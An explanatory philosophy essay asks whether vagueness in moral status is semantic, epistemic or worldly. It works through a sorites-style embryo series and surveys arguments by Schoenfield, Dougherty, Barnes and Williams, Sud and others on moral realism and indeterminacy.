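# Is Vagueness in Moral Status a Feature of the World or of Language?

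## What it means for moral status to be vague

A being has moral status when it matters morally for its own sake, and not only because of its worth to someone else. Healthy adult humans have moral status and fingernails do not. People hesitate about cases in between, such as human fetuses partway through development. Some of this hesitation comes from missing facts, and some from moral disagreement. But some seems to remain even when everyone has the facts, because development is gradual and no moment in it looks like the one at which a human comes to matter in the way that persons do. Moral status therefore appears to be vague, as baldness and tallness are. Philosophers disagree about whether this vagueness comes from imprecise moral words, limits on human knowledge, or moral facts that are themselves unsettled.

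### The incubator and the sorites argument

Tom Dougherty's *Vagueness and Indeterminacy in Ethics* opens with a case from an unpublished manuscript by the philosopher David Manley. In an artificial incubator, a zygote grows from a single cell into a child who can survive outside it. At the start, many people would sooner end the zygote's life than a cat's, but by the end it would be monstrous to kill the child instead of the cat. An observer with a powerful enough microscope would see only cells multiplying and differentiating. Dougherty asks whether there is some millisecond, or some strand of protein, at which it stops being permissible to end the human's life instead of the cat's.

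The case yields a sorites argument, an argument that moves from a clear case to a clear non-case by steps too small to seem to matter. In outline:

1. It is permissible to end the life of the one-celled zygote rather than a cat's.
2. If it is permissible to end the developing human's life rather than a cat's at one moment, it is still permissible a millisecond later.
3. The zygote develops, without a break, into a three-year-old child.
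4. So it is permissible to end a three-year-old child's life rather than a cat's.

Premise 1 is appealing because a cat can suffer and a single cell cannot. Some philosophers will reject it because they hold that the potential to develop sophisticated mental capacities is enough for the highest moral status. Premise 3 is ordinary biology. Premise 2 is appealing because a millisecond's growth adds almost nothing to whatever makes a being matter, and it is hard to believe that so slight a change could turn a permissible killing into a grave wrong.

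Yet anyone who keeps premise 1 has to reject premise 2. Getting from the zygote to the child takes more than a hundred billion applications of premise 2. The logician George Boolos pointed out that a premise of this kind looks bad even apart from the paradox, since it entails absurd claims about long intervals as well as plausible claims about short ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* reports his point and explains why it brings so little relief. In classical logic, denying premise 2 means accepting that the permission lapses at some particular millisecond, which most people find as hard to believe as the conclusion they were trying to escape.

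### The embryo series

A coarser version of the case is easier to handle. We can compare a human developing in an incubator with itself from one day to the next, from fertilization to day 270, and ask whether it has full moral status on each day. We can call this the embryo series, although "fetus" is the usual word for the later stages.

Full moral status is the status people ordinarily attribute to persons. *The Grounds of Moral Status*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes it mainly as a very stringent presumption against killing a being, experimenting on it or making it suffer. This presumption normally holds even when killing one such being would save several others. Some philosophers add strong reasons to help the being and treat it fairly. All beings with full moral status have it equally. People commonly attribute it to infants, but there is no consensus about fetuses.

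Suppose a human developing in an incubator clearly lacks full moral status on day 1, clearly has it by day 270, and is a borderline case on day 150. The figure of 150 days comes from Miriam Schoenfield's *Moral Vagueness Is Ontic Vagueness* (2016), in which she imagines a couple considering an abortion for a slight reason and asks whether it would be permissible at 150 days, at 151, at 151.5. Whether an abortion is permissible depends on the pregnant woman's claims as well as the fetus's status, so the incubator case isolates the question of status. Let the candidate boundaries for the start of full status be days 140, 150 and 160. On day 150, the human has full status under the first two boundaries but lacks it under the third.

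These figures are stipulations, and nothing depends on them. Someone who thinks that zygotes have full status, or that newborns do not, can build a different series. Schoenfield expects most plausible moral theories to leave some vagueness about what is permissible, with two exceptions. One is a theory that always requires the act that brings the most pleasure, if there is no vagueness about how much pleasure each act brings. The other is a theory with no on/off notions such as "permissible".

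Calling day 150 a borderline case means that "has full moral status" neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply to the human on that day. The term "borderline case" is neutral about why. A precisification is an admissible way of making a vague term precise, meaning that it draws a sharp line without reclassifying clear cases. Lines at days 140, 150 and 160 are all precisifications of "has full moral status", but a line at day 2 is not, because it reclassifies clear cases.

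Two operators help in stating the views. "Determinately p" means that p holds and is not borderline. "It is indeterminate whether p" means that p is borderline, so that:

*it is indeterminate whether p* if and only if *not determinately p, and not determinately not-p.*

The human on day 1 determinately lacks full moral status, and the human on day 270 determinately has it. It is indeterminate whether the human on day 150 has it, and so also indeterminate whether that human lacks it. Usage varies in the literature. Barnes and Williams (2009), in *A theory of metaphysical indeterminacy*, use "indefinite" for the neutral notion and reserve "indeterminate" for cases that involve more than ignorance. They also argue that the neutral notion comes before any theory of its source, because young children can, with a little help, sort cases into the definite and the indefinite, and no one would credit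 them with views about semantics.

The three candidates are a simplification, because a real series would have many more, with no clear first or last among them, just as it is unclear when twilight begins as well as when day ends. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness, and some think it is an illusion. Giacomo Floris and Dick Timmer (2025) argue in *Arbitrariness and the Threshold for Moral Status* that a borderline zone must stop somewhere or it would spread over the whole series, and that wherever it stops, two nearly identical beings fall on different sides of its edge. Anyone who believes in higher-order vagueness will answer that the edge of the zone is no sharper than the boundary it replaced.

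### Three accounts of day 150

On the semantic account, the vagueness exists because speakers have never settled which precise property "full moral status" refers to. Properties that begin on day 140, day 150 and day 160 all fit what people say about the clear cases. The sentence "The human at day 150 has full moral status" is true if the phrase refers to either of the first two properties and false if it refers to the third, so on the usual version of the account it is neither true nor false. The human definitely has the first two properties and lacks the third, and the only unsettled question is which property the phrase refers to.

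Defenders of the epistemic account hold that the boundary is sharp and that vagueness is a special kind of ignorance about where it lies. If full status begins on day 160, for example, the sentence about day 150 is false, though nobody can know this. The best-known version is Timothy Williamson's, which *Vague Value* (Dougherty 2013) explains with the example of baldness. Had speakers used "bald" slightly differently, its meaning and its cut-off would have shifted slightly too. Someone who happened to believe the truth about the cut-off could therefore easily have been wrong, and a belief that is right by that sort of luck is not knowledge.

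On the worldly account, the world itself leaves it unsettled whether the human at day 150 has full status, and our words or ignorance explain at most part of this. Barnes and Williams's working definition is that p is indeterminate in this way when it is indefinite whether p and the source of the indefiniteness is the world itself rather than our representations of it. They offer this to identify the idea, not to analyze what worldly indeterminacy is. Such indeterminacy is also called "ontic" or "metaphysical" vagueness.

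A philosopher can give different accounts of vagueness for different words. Dougherty gives the example of someone who treats the vagueness of "kitten" as semantic but that of "feline" as vagueness in the world, because they think felines are a natural kind and kittens are not. A borderline case can also have more than one source. Someone could think that the moral facts are unsettled across part of the embryo series and that loose usage makes more of the series unclear.

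### Barnes's test and moral realism

Schoenfield uses a test from the metaphysician Elizabeth Barnes to distinguish worldly indeterminacy from the alternatives. The test is whether the indeterminacy would remain for an all-knowing speaker of a perfect language. A perfect language has all and only the predicates needed to describe completely and accurately how things fundamentally are.

Each half of the test rules out one rival to the worldly account. If the epistemic account is right, an all-knowing speaker knows where the boundary falls, and day 150 is not a borderline case for them. If the semantic account is right, the indeterminacy comes from an imperfect vocabulary and disappears once the speaker has a better one. If the worldly account is right, a speaker who knows everything about the human and has the best possible words for describing it must still report that it is indeterminate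 whether the human has full status. Dougherty notes that a perfectly precise language would be too precise to describe such a world correctly.

The test depends heavily on which words a perfect language contains. It presumably does not contain "bald", because an all-knowing speaker could describe a man's hair completely by listing the number, length and position of every hair on his head. The vagueness of "bald" therefore never comes up. Whether the perfect language can also omit "full moral status" depends on what moral facts are like. Robust moral realism is the view that moral truths are necessary (they could not have been otherwise) and that moral properties belong to the deep structure of the world, however we conceive of it. A robust realist cannot drop moral words from the perfect language, because a description without them would omit part of how things fundamentally are. Schoenfield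 argues on this basis that robust realists must place moral vagueness in the world.

Robust realists, like most other moral philosophers, also accept supervenience, the principle that two cases cannot differ morally without differing in some non-moral respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* gives the general idea as a slogan, "there cannot be an A-difference without a B-difference". If two humans in two incubators are alike cell for cell on day 150, and alike in their history and surroundings, then one cannot have full status while the other lacks it. But supervenience permits a sharp boundary between day 149 and day 150, because the human on one day differs from the human on the next in millions of non-moral ways. Premise 2 of the sorites argument needs a stronger principle, that a tiny non-moral difference never makes a large moral one, and a philosopher can reject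 that while accepting supervenience.

### What vagueness is not

Someone who has lost the incubator's log may not know whether the human inside is at day 100 or day 200, but finding the log would settle the matter. The *Vagueness* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such cases relative borderline cases, because they are unclear only relative to a particular way of finding out, and reserves "absolute" for those that no possible inquiry could settle. The embryo series concerns the absolute kind, since it assumes everyone knows the human's age, anatomy and capacities at each day. The distinction still holds on the epistemic account, because no log or microscope could remove the ignorance that account describes. But people sometimes declare a question unanswerable too soon. An anatomist can tell where a snake's tail begins by finding where the rib cage ends, even though the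 question sounds like a riddle about a vague word. The assumption that day 150 is an absolute borderline case of moral status is plausible, but it could turn out to be wrong.

Vagueness also differs from having status to a degree. Floris and Timmer distinguish two things that might come in degrees, the status and the property that gives rise to it, such as sentience or the capacity for reasoning. If status itself rises smoothly through development, the human on day 150 may determinately have a middling amount, which would make it a clear case of partial status rather than a borderline case of full status. A well-known objection to this scalar view is that, applied to adults, it could imply that more intelligent people have a stronger right not to be killed. Philosophers who want all persons to be equals therefore tend to posit a threshold, which introduces vagueness about where on a continuous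 property the threshold lies. Vagueness can also arise on the scalar view, about how much status makes a killing wrong.

Two things are incommensurable in value when neither is better than the other and yet they are not equally good. Some people say this of the creativity of Michelangelo and Mozart. In *Vague Value*, Dougherty uses the embryo to show that vagueness is different from incommensurability. There seems to be no precise point at which destroying the embryo becomes wrong, but it is hard to say which two values are supposed to be incommensurable. Incommensurability can also be vague itself. In an imagined series of ever less creative Michelangelos, the last is plainly less creative than Mozart, but no sharp line divides those who can be ranked against Mozart from those who cannot. Other philosophers, including John Broome, have proposed explaining apparent incommensurability as vagueness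 in comparisons, in which case a theory of vagueness would have to account for it too.

A legislature can set a precise threshold where morality seems to have none. Floris and Timmer give the example of the voting age: three is too young and thirty too old, a defensible range might run from sixteen to twenty-one, and legislators pick a number within it. A statute could likewise forbid experiments on humans in incubators from day 150 onward, and there might be excellent reasons for it. The statute would settle what researchers may legally do, but neither passing nor repealing it would change the human's moral status. Floris and Timmer add that if convention could set the threshold for moral status, it could also validate prejudiced accounts of who matters.

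### Whether there is an answer to look for

Much vagueness is harmless. The apple Kidd's Orange Red has a colour somewhere between orange and red. Schoenfield observes that even an apple enthusiast who has measured the fruit's reflectance will not lie awake wondering whether it is really red. Only a fact about the word "red" could still settle the question. People do lie awake wondering whether it is permissible to end a life, and they do not think they are wondering about a word.

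The three accounts have different implications for someone in that position. If the epistemic account is correct, there is an answer about day 150 but no way to find it. If the semantic account is correct, there is no answer yet, and a community could supply one by deciding what to mean by "full moral status". Dougherty shows how odd this sounds with a challenge he credits to Schoenfield. In it, a person is agonizing over an act that seems borderline wrong, and a linguistic anthropologist reports that, on closer study, the community's conventions do apply "wrong" to it. It is not obvious that the report should end the agonizing. If the indeterminacy is worldly, there is no hidden answer, and a decision about words would only answer a different question.

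The difference also affects what a person risks by acting. If there is an unknowable boundary, someone who ends the human's life at day 150 may have killed a being with full moral status. If the matter is unsettled in the world, there is no hidden fact for that person to have got wrong. The usual reasoning about moral risk, which weighs the chance that a being has full status against the chance that it does not, then needs some other basis.

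## The argument that moral vagueness must be in the world

Schoenfield argues that if robust moral realism is true and there is moral vagueness, then that vagueness is in the world. A robust moral realist therefore can't choose freely among the semantic, epistemic and worldly accounts of vagueness in moral words, as a philosopher can for a word like "bald". Schoenfield does not try to prove that robust realism is true or that there is moral vagueness, though she finds robust realism plausible.

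Schoenfield uses vagueness "in the world" to mean only vagueness that meets Barnes's test, and she takes no position on whether there are vague objects or vague properties. She argues by elimination: if neither a semantic nor an epistemic account works, the worldly account remains. She concedes that this does not cover every possibility, since someone might trace the vagueness to language and ignorance together, or to some feature of them that nobody has yet identified. She also does not defend worldly indeterminacy, which has well-known critics, including Gareth Evans and David Lewis. A reader who agrees with them can reject her conclusion and instead give up either robust realism or the belief that anything is morally vague.

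The answer also affects arguments within ethics. Deontologists hold that some acts are wrong even when they would do the most good. Critics reply that if enough lives can outweigh one person's mild discomfort, there must be a smallest number that does, and any such number would be arbitrary. Schoenfield points out that if moral vagueness is in the world, it is not clear that such a number exists. It would likewise be unclear whether some day in the embryo series must be the first day of full moral status.

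### Cases of borderline permissibility

Schoenfield's cases concern whether acts are permissible. In Diversions, Darryl is watching his two-year-old daughter in a city park. He may look away for one second but not for five minutes. May he look away for 30 seconds, or for 31? In Abortions, the source of the 150-day figure, Cheryl and her partner realize that continuing a pregnancy would mean missing a long-planned holiday with friends, though missing it would not affect their lives much. Schoenfield supposes that an abortion for this reason is permissible after one day and impermissible after nine months. In Amputations, it is wrong to cut off one person's arm to save one other person's life, but permissible to save a billion lives that way.

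A result about permissibility also applies to moral status if the two are closely enough linked. Suppose someone could save several people by ending the life of the human in the incubator. Full moral status normally rules out killing even for that purpose, so suppose that the killing is wrong if the human has full status and permissible if not. If it is indeterminate whether the killing is permissible on day 150, it is then also indeterminate whether the human has full status. Schoenfield does not make this inference herself, and anyone who thinks that a lesser status would also make the killing wrong needs a different example.

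### If usage can shift the reference

A robust realist cannot leave moral words out of a perfect language. One who prefers the semantic account must therefore hold that these words, though vague in English, are precise in a perfect language. Whether they can be precise depends on what makes a word like "permissible" refer to what it does.

Schoenfield imagines a community called Liberal, whose members are like us except that they use "permissible" a little more generously. In a case like Darryl's, we might unhesitatingly say that a 50-second diversion is impermissible, while they unhesitatingly say that it is permissible. If their sentence "A 50-second diversion is permissible" is true when they say it, then "permissible" is a shifty term, meaning that its reference changes when a community applies it slightly differently. If the sentence is false in Liberal, as it is here, the term is stable.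 Schoenfield's word is "rigid", but Sud (2019), in *Moral Vagueness as Semantic Vagueness*, prefers "stable" because "rigid" already has another meaning in the philosophy of language. Since a stable term is one that is not shifty, every semantic account has to treat "permissible" as one or the other.

If a father in Liberal looks away for 50 seconds and says that this is permissible, he is right on the shifty view. A realist cannot explain this by saying that his neighbours' approval makes the act permissible. Some duties depend on convention, since what counts as rude varies from place to place, but there is no reason to think that every borderline case is like that. The explanation must be that his word "permissible" means something slightly different from ours. It applies to a somewhat larger set of acts, which includes his, so his claim is true even though the act is impermissible in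 our sense. The meaning of "bald" presumably shifts in the same way.

So far the shifty view is consistent with the letter of moral realism. The difficulty arises when someone has to decide what to do. Cheryl and her partner are agonizing over whether an abortion at 150 days is permissible when a linguistic anthropologist knocks on the door. She hands over a mass of survey data about how their community uses the word "permissible" and leaves. The couple happen to be expert philosophers of language. They work through the night and discover that the community's usage fits only those precisifications of "permissible" that allow the abortion. By morning they are relieved, having reasoned roughly as follows:

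1. Given how the community uses its words, the sentence "An abortion at 150 days is permissible" is true.
2. If that sentence is true, an abortion at 150 days is permissible.
3. So an abortion at 150 days is permissible.

Premise 1 is a finding about language and premise 2 is nearly a truism, yet the conclusion answers the moral question that troubled the couple. Schoenfield finds it implausible that anyone could answer a moral question this way, especially if realism is true, and she concludes that realists should reject the shifty view. She doesn't object to using this method for "bald", since anyone who cared about a borderline case of baldness could sensibly ask the anthropologist.

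Schoenfield's objection to the shifty view concerns how a person could find out whether an act is permissible. The view does not imply that an abortion would have been wrong if people had spoken differently, since a change in usage would have changed the meaning of the sentence but not the abortion itself. Schoenfield also distinguishes her objection from a point about testimony. The fact that many people call an act permissible might be some evidence that it is, though philosophers dispute how much weight moral testimony deserves. On the shifty view, a survey of usage would matter for a different reason, because usage helps to determine what "permissible" refers to.

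In Schoenfield's story, the data settle the matter, so the abortion only seemed to be a borderline case. Dougherty considers cases that the conventions leave open. With a colour word, as with Kidd's apple, nothing is then left to wonder about. But suppose someone who is torn over whether to destroy a nineteen-week fetus learns that the conventions for "permissible" leave that case open. This person knows the biology and the linguistics but still has to decide what to do. Facts about usage therefore seem unable to end the deliberation, whether or not they settle how the word applies.

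The philosopher Matti Eklund asked Schoenfield whether this is a problem for everyone, since premise 2 is true on any account, and so anyone who learns what "permissible" refers to can work out what is permissible. She answers that someone could learn what the word refers to from usage data alone only if the shifty view is true. If the word is stable, finding out what it refers to also requires some moral knowledge.

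It also matters that the shifts are small, because Cheryl can draw a moral conclusion from the survey only if the candidate meanings are close together. A German speaker who knows no English could hear that an abortion does not fall under the English word "permissible" and learn nothing about morality, since for all they know the word means something unrelated.

Disagreement gives a separate reason to think that moral terms are stable. Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons devised the "moral twin earth" cases to which this argument appeals. In Sud's version, another community uses "wrong" for the same practical purposes as we do, and blames people for doing what it calls wrong, but applies the word to slightly different acts. If "wrong" is shifty, then when they deny that some amputation is wrong and we insist that it is, both sides may be correct in their own sense of the word, and so not disagree.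 Intuitively, though, they do disagree. Schoenfield mentions this worry only briefly, but it gives a realist who is unmoved by the anthropologist a reason to avoid the shifty view.

### Reference magnetism

If "permissible" is stable, the members of Liberal are mistaken about 50-second diversions even though they all agree. That stability needs explaining, because most vague words are shifty. Delia Graff Fara and Agustín Rayo hold that the truth of a vague sentence depends mainly on the speaker's purposes. When someone says "My neighbour is the tall one" to pick him out of a crowd, that purpose helps to settle who counts as tall. Schoenfield replies that this works only when the speaker is interested in something other than tallness. People who ask whether an act is permissible often want to know just that, and have no further purpose that could settle what the word applies to.

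Reference magnetism, the theory that words tend to refer to the more natural of the properties that roughly fit their use, is a more promising explanation. A property is natural in David Lewis's sense if it marks a real division in the world and not just a convenient grouping. Dougherty's example is "orangutan". Usage alone may not draw a sharp line around the orangutans, but if they form a natural kind and people's use of the word comes close to it, the word refers to that kind. It would still do so if people began to misapply it to a few other apes.

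Robust realists can say the same about morality, because they think moral properties belong to the deep structure of the world. The word "permissible" could then refer to the same property both here and in Liberal. Cheryl could not use a survey to find out which property this is. She would have to learn which candidate marks the real moral division, and it is not strange that knowing this would answer her question.

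This explanation, however, works by giving the word a single referent. If one precise property attracts "permissible", then "permissible" is precise, and the semantic account of its vagueness is false. A defender of the semantic account therefore needs several equally strong magnets. Dougherty describes how two ways of grouping red-haired apes might differ only over one ancestral ape and be equally natural, so that it is indeterminate which one "orangutan" refers to. Several precise moral properties could likewise be equally natural, leaving it indeterminate which one "permissible" refers to. Schoenfield asks whether a community's usage can narrow down these tied properties.

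Suppose that it can. Let P30 be the property that permits diversions of up to 30 seconds in a case like Darryl's, and so on up to P40, and let all of these properties be equally natural. Two communities could then differ in what their word "permissible" applies to:

| | Diversions of 30 to 35 seconds | Diversions of 35 to 40 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Community A | Indeterminate | Determinately not permissible |
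| Community B | Determinately permissible | Indeterminate |

The word determinately applies to a 33-second diversion in community B, but the same diversion is a borderline case in community A. The communities differ only in how people talk, so the word is shifty after all. The anthropologist is useful again, because people unsure which community they lived in could learn from a survey that a 33-second diversion is permissible.

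Sud explains why the usual form of reference magnetism leads to this result. A word refers to whichever property has the highest combined score for naturalness and fit with usage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that boundaries for full moral status at days 140, 150 and 160 each score 10 for naturalness and 5 for fit. They tie at 15, so the reference of "full moral status" is undecided. If people then become slightly more willing to attribute full status at day 145, and the fit of the day-140 boundary rises to 5.1 while the other scores stay the same or fall, "full moral status" refers to the day-140 boundary and is no longer vague. Giving naturalness much more weight would not change this, because all three boundaries are equally natural.

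If instead usage cannot narrow the range, people could consistently refuse to call 40-second diversions permissible, and it would still be indeterminate whether their word applies to them. This makes the term stable, but Schoenfield doubts that reference magnetism could produce this result. As philosophers usually understand it, magnetism draws a word away from less natural properties towards more natural ones. It does not keep a word indeterminate among all the equally natural properties nearby when usage fits only one of them.

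She also argues that such a view would place the vagueness in the world. If "permissible" would remain vague even with everyone agreeing without hesitation about every case, it is hard to see how speakers of any language could make their moral words precise. Speakers of a perfect language would have the same problem, so by Barnes's test the vagueness is in the world.

### Conceptual role semantics

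The other explanation of stability is conceptual role semantics, which Ralph Wedgwood developed for moral terms. On this theory, a moral word refers to whatever best fits its role in practical reasoning, not to what people happen to apply it to. Wedgwood's main example is "all things considered better than", which he treats as a relation between an act x, an alternative y, an agent z and a time t. The phrase's role is to lead from a judgment to a preference, so someone who accepts "It is better for me to do x than y at t" goes on to prefer doing x.

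An inference from one belief to another is valid if it preserves truth, but preferences are not true or false. Wedgwood therefore counts an inference to a preference as valid if it preserves correctness, where a correct preference is one that the goals of practical reason permit. "Better than" refers to the relation that makes the inference valid. In outline, and as a matter of necessity:

*x is better than y for z to do at t* if and only if *it is correct for z to prefer x to y at t, and a mistake for z to prefer y to x at t.*

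Some philosophers doubt that a moral word's practical role can determine which property it refers to. Schroeter and Schroeter (2003), in *A slim semantics for thin moral terms?*, argue that, on one interpretation, Wedgwood's account does not justify assigning any normative property to a moral word.

If the theory does work, it explains why moral terms are stable. The members of Liberal use "permissible" to guide their conduct, as we do, and their more relaxed view of diversions does not change which property best suits that role. To resolve her deliberation, Cheryl would need a philosopher to tell her which property that is, and Schoenfield sees nothing wrong with the idea that this information could help.

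As with magnetism, the difficulty comes from adding vagueness. In Amputations, it is better to cut off the arm if this saves a billion lives and not if it saves one, and there seems to be no sharp boundary between the two. A conceptual role theorist might say that it is indeterminate which rules of reasoning make up the role of "better than". For example, the phrase could be undecided between what is better given the agent's limited information and what is better given all the facts. But choosing between these would not tell anyone how many lives justify the amputation. The indeterminacy must therefore concern which relation makes the rules valid. Schoenfield argues from two premises that this kind of indeterminacy is worldly:

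A robust realist who accepts conceptual role semantics should think that a perfect language has predicates for the properties and relations that make the rules of practical reasoning valid.

If it is indeterminate which properties and relations make those rules valid, and a perfect language has predicates for them, then some of its predicates lack precise application conditions.

Premise A follows from realism, which requires a perfect language to have moral predicates, and conceptual role semantics, which identifies moral properties with the properties that make the rules valid. Schoenfield supports premise B by supposing the opposite. If the predicates in question stood for precise properties, those properties would be the ones that make the rules valid, and it would be determinate which properties do so. Together, A and B imply that all-knowing speakers of a perfect language would still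 encounter moral vagueness.

The embryo series illustrates the result. Suppose "full moral status" refers to whatever property makes it correct to refuse to kill a being even to save several others. All-knowing speakers could invent one word for the property that begins on day 140 and another for the property that begins on day 160. They would know that the human at day 150 has the first property but not the second. But if it is unsettled which of these properties makes the refusal correct, having the new words will not settle whether they should refuse.

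Schoenfield considers one way to keep the perfect language precise. Its moral predicates could refer to precise properties that are merely candidates for making the rules valid, meaning that for each property it is indeterminate whether it does. But something would have to select one candidate over the others. That would most likely be usage, which would make the predicates shifty again.

The argument from A and B leaves room for language to play a part in moral vagueness. What our moral words refer to is still indeterminate, but because the world does not settle which properties make the rules valid. Schoenfield therefore narrows her target to "purely" semantic accounts, on which there is semantic vagueness but no worldly vagueness. She cites Barnes's observation that almost any plausible example of worldly vagueness would also be an example of semantic vagueness.

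### The premises that bear the weight

Schoenfield's case against shifty accounts depends on the claim that survey data could settle Cheryl's question if "permissible" were shifty. Wen (2024), in *Towards a Realist Shifty Semantic Account of Moral Vagueness*, rejects this claim, arguing that usage influences what a word refers to but does not completely determine it. Wen also reports related objections from Abasnezhad and from Hawthorne, whose *Moral Vagueness and Epistemicism* defends the epistemic account. If these objections are right, the realist's reasons for treating moral terms as stable come mainly from cases of disagreement, such as moral twin earth.

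Her case against stable accounts depends on there being no other explanation of stability, which she does not claim to have proved. It also assumes that a perfect language is one people speak, and that its moral words get their reference in the same way as ours. Sud denies that a perfect language has to be one anybody could speak, or that its moral words must have the same conceptual roles as English ones. This matters because a language that nobody speaks could simply assign a precise property to each word. The vagueness of "permissible" in English would then be no evidence that any word in the perfect language is vague.

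Even if she is right about semantic accounts, she must also rule out epistemic ones to complete her argument by elimination. She objects to Williamson's epistemic account partly because it too requires moral words to be shifty.

Even if a perfect language must have some moral words, it does not obviously need the word "permissible". A realist could hold that the fundamental moral facts concern something else, such as the strength of reasons, and that permissibility depends on them much as baldness depends on hairs. Sud leaves room for such a view. A perfect language could then omit "permissible", and the word's vagueness would not show that anything fundamental is vague.

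Sud suggests that "being a person" is both stable and vague. If so, Schoenfield's reasoning would apply directly to personhood. But "full moral status" may only summarize how others ought to treat a being, and even a robust realist could leave it out of a perfect language. To reach Schoenfield's conclusion about day 150, a realist would have to hold either that full moral status is fundamental or that the more basic moral facts it depends on are also unsettled.

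## What indeterminacy in the world would consist in

Schoenfield argues by elimination and does not explain what it would be for the world to leave the moral status of the human at day 150 unsettled. A realist who accepts the argument still needs a theory of this, and making that theory compatible with realism is harder than it looks.

### Candidate worlds

Barnes and Williams treat indeterminacy as a feature of reality that nothing more basic explains. When it is indeterminate whether p, there are only two ways for things to be, p and not-p, and it is unsettled which obtains. Their example is Fred, a fetus at an intermediate stage of development, for whom it is indeterminate whether he has the cognitive capacities that would make him a person. On their view, Fred either is a person or is not, and it is unsettled which. They deny that he has a halfway property of being sort of a person, or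 that he stands in a halfway relation to personhood.

To show how to reason about such cases, they use possible worlds, understood as abstract and complete descriptions of how things might be. A description is complete if, for every proposition p, it includes either p or not-p. If everything in reality were settled, exactly one description would be determinately correct. If something is unsettled, several stay in the running, because none of them determinately misdescribes reality. We can call these the candidate worlds. Then:

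*determinately p* if and only if *p holds at every candidate world*;

*it is indeterminate whether p* if and only if *p holds at some candidate worlds and not at others.*

Suppose that moral status is the only unsettled matter in the embryo series. The candidate worlds then agree about every cell of the human in the incubator and differ only over when full status begins:

| Full status begins on | Day 139 | Day 150 | Day 160 |
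|---|---|---|---|
| Day 140 | Lacks it | Has it | Has it |
| Day 150 | Lacks it | Has it | Has it |
| Day 160 | Lacks it | Lacks it | Has it |
| Result | Determinately lacks it | Indeterminate | Determinately has it |

Each candidate world is precise, so "The human at day 150 either has full status or lacks it" holds at all three. The sentence is therefore determinately true, even though neither half is. The other laws of classical logic hold for the same reason. Barnes and Williams also keep bivalence, the principle that every statement is either true or false. They count a statement as true if and only if it holds at the one world that describes reality correctly. It is determinate that there is exactly one such world, but indeterminate which one. So "The human at day 150 has full status" is either true or false, but it is indeterminate which.

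At every candidate world, some day is the first day of full status, so it is determinately true that there is a first day, although no day is determinately the first. Schoenfield left it unclear whether worldly vagueness allows for a first day, or for a smallest number of lives that justifies an amputation, but on this model both exist. Deontologists who hoped to escape the charge of arbitrary thresholds can only reply that no particular number is determinately the threshold.

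The model resembles the epistemic account in keeping classical logic, bivalence and a first day. Barnes and Williams distinguish the two by what makes day 150 unclear. On the epistemic account it is a fact about what people can know, whereas on theirs it is a basic fact about indeterminacy that doesn't involve knowledge. Williams (2011), in *Classicism and Indeterminacy*, discusses how classical theories of this kind can be distinguished from the view that we are merely ignorant of sharp boundaries, and argues that they have distinctive consequences for what to believe and do.

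Eklund (2011), in *Being Metaphysically Unsettled*, points out that if the human at day 150 either has full status or lacks it, and it is indeterminate which, then some sentence of the form "p, and it is indeterminate whether p" must be true. He asks how a world where p is false could be a way of making reality precise if p is the case. Barnes and Williams can say that only a determinate p rules such a world out, but Eklund doubts that this describes anything recognizable. He also suggests that someone could accept their metaphysics and describe it just as well in a three-valued language, in which the sentence about day 150 is neither true nor false. Barnes and Williams, in *Response to Eklund*, answer that the choice is not merely verbal, because truth is the aim of belief and a condition of knowledge. They concede that their reasons for building the theory around classical logic are mostly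 dialectical, and in many cases pragmatic.

The table also has a sharp boundary, because the human determinately lacks full status on day 139 but not on day 140. Barnes and Williams describe two ways to respond. One is to use a more general version of the model, in which it can be indeterminate which worlds are candidates. This blurs the boundary. The other is to deny that "determinately indeterminate" expresses a further thought, on the ground that indeterminacy is not a third status a being can have. A serious drawback of this restriction, in its simplest form, is that it also prevents anyone from saying that something might have been indeterminate.

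### Missing levels and degrees of truth

Jessica Wilson locates the indeterminacy in the state of affairs itself. She distinguishes a determinable property, such as being red, from its more specific determinates, such as being scarlet. A state of affairs is indeterminate when a thing has a determinable property but no unique determinate of it, either because it has none or because it has more than one. For example, an iridescent feather is coloured but has no single colour if it is red from one angle and blue from another.

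Day 150 fits this pattern if moral status comes in levels, such as low, middling and full. The human at day 150 might have moral status without having it at any particular level. Or it might have full status relative to its potential and middling status relative to its present capacities. Either way, it is a settled fact that the human is in that condition.

In the version with no level, a human with no level of status does not have full status, because full status is one of the levels. If only full status rules out killing a being to save several others, then killing that human to save several others is permissible, which surprisingly settles a question that seemed open. Anyone who thinks full status is the only kind also cannot accept this account, because having some status would then be the same as having full status.

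Elizabeth Barnes, following Crispin Wright, objects more generally to treating indeterminacy as a separate state. If being indeterminate is just another way for things to be, nothing is unsettled between p and not-p. Wright's evidence is that people usually feel torn between two verdicts in borderline cases, rather than sure that the case deserves a third. Eklund thinks this describes vagueness well but describes other supposed indeterminacy, such as an open future, poorly. Wright's description seems to fit Cheryl and her partner. Wilson, in *Are There Indeterminate States of Affairs?*, defends her account against objections from Barnes and Ross Cameron.

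A different approach uses degrees. Rosen and Smith (2004), in *Worldly Indeterminacy*, argue that anyone who accepts a "fuzzy" semantics for vague words is already committed to vague properties. On a fuzzy semantics, a sentence can have any degree of truth from 0 (false) to 1 (true), and a thing can have a property to a degree. Suppose that the degree to which the human has full status rises evenly from 0 on day 140 to 1 on day 160, so that it is 0.5 on day 150. This differs from the scalar view, on which the human would have a middling status on that day rather than *full* status to degree 0.5.

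The sorites argument then fails gradually. Each day changes the degree by only 0.05, so each claim that one more day makes no difference is almost completely true, but twenty such claims lead from a truth to a falsehood. On the most familiar rules, an "or" sentence is only as true as the truer of its halves. "The human at day 150 either has full status or lacks it" is then true only to degree 0.5, which violates the classical law of excluded middle.

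Rosen and Smith distinguish vague properties from sharp ones by how specific they are. Constantinescu explains in *Moral Vagueness* that their sharp properties are maximally specific, like one exact shade of blue, while a vague property such as being blue covers a range of them. Constantinescu corrects this account by pointing out that being taller than 186 cm but not taller than 189 cm covers a range and is still sharp, so a vague property must cover a range without exact limits. Full moral status would then cover a range of more specific moral properties, with no exact point at which the range begins. Constantinescu doubts that every moral realist can accept such properties, and uses this doubt as part of a dilemma for moral realists.

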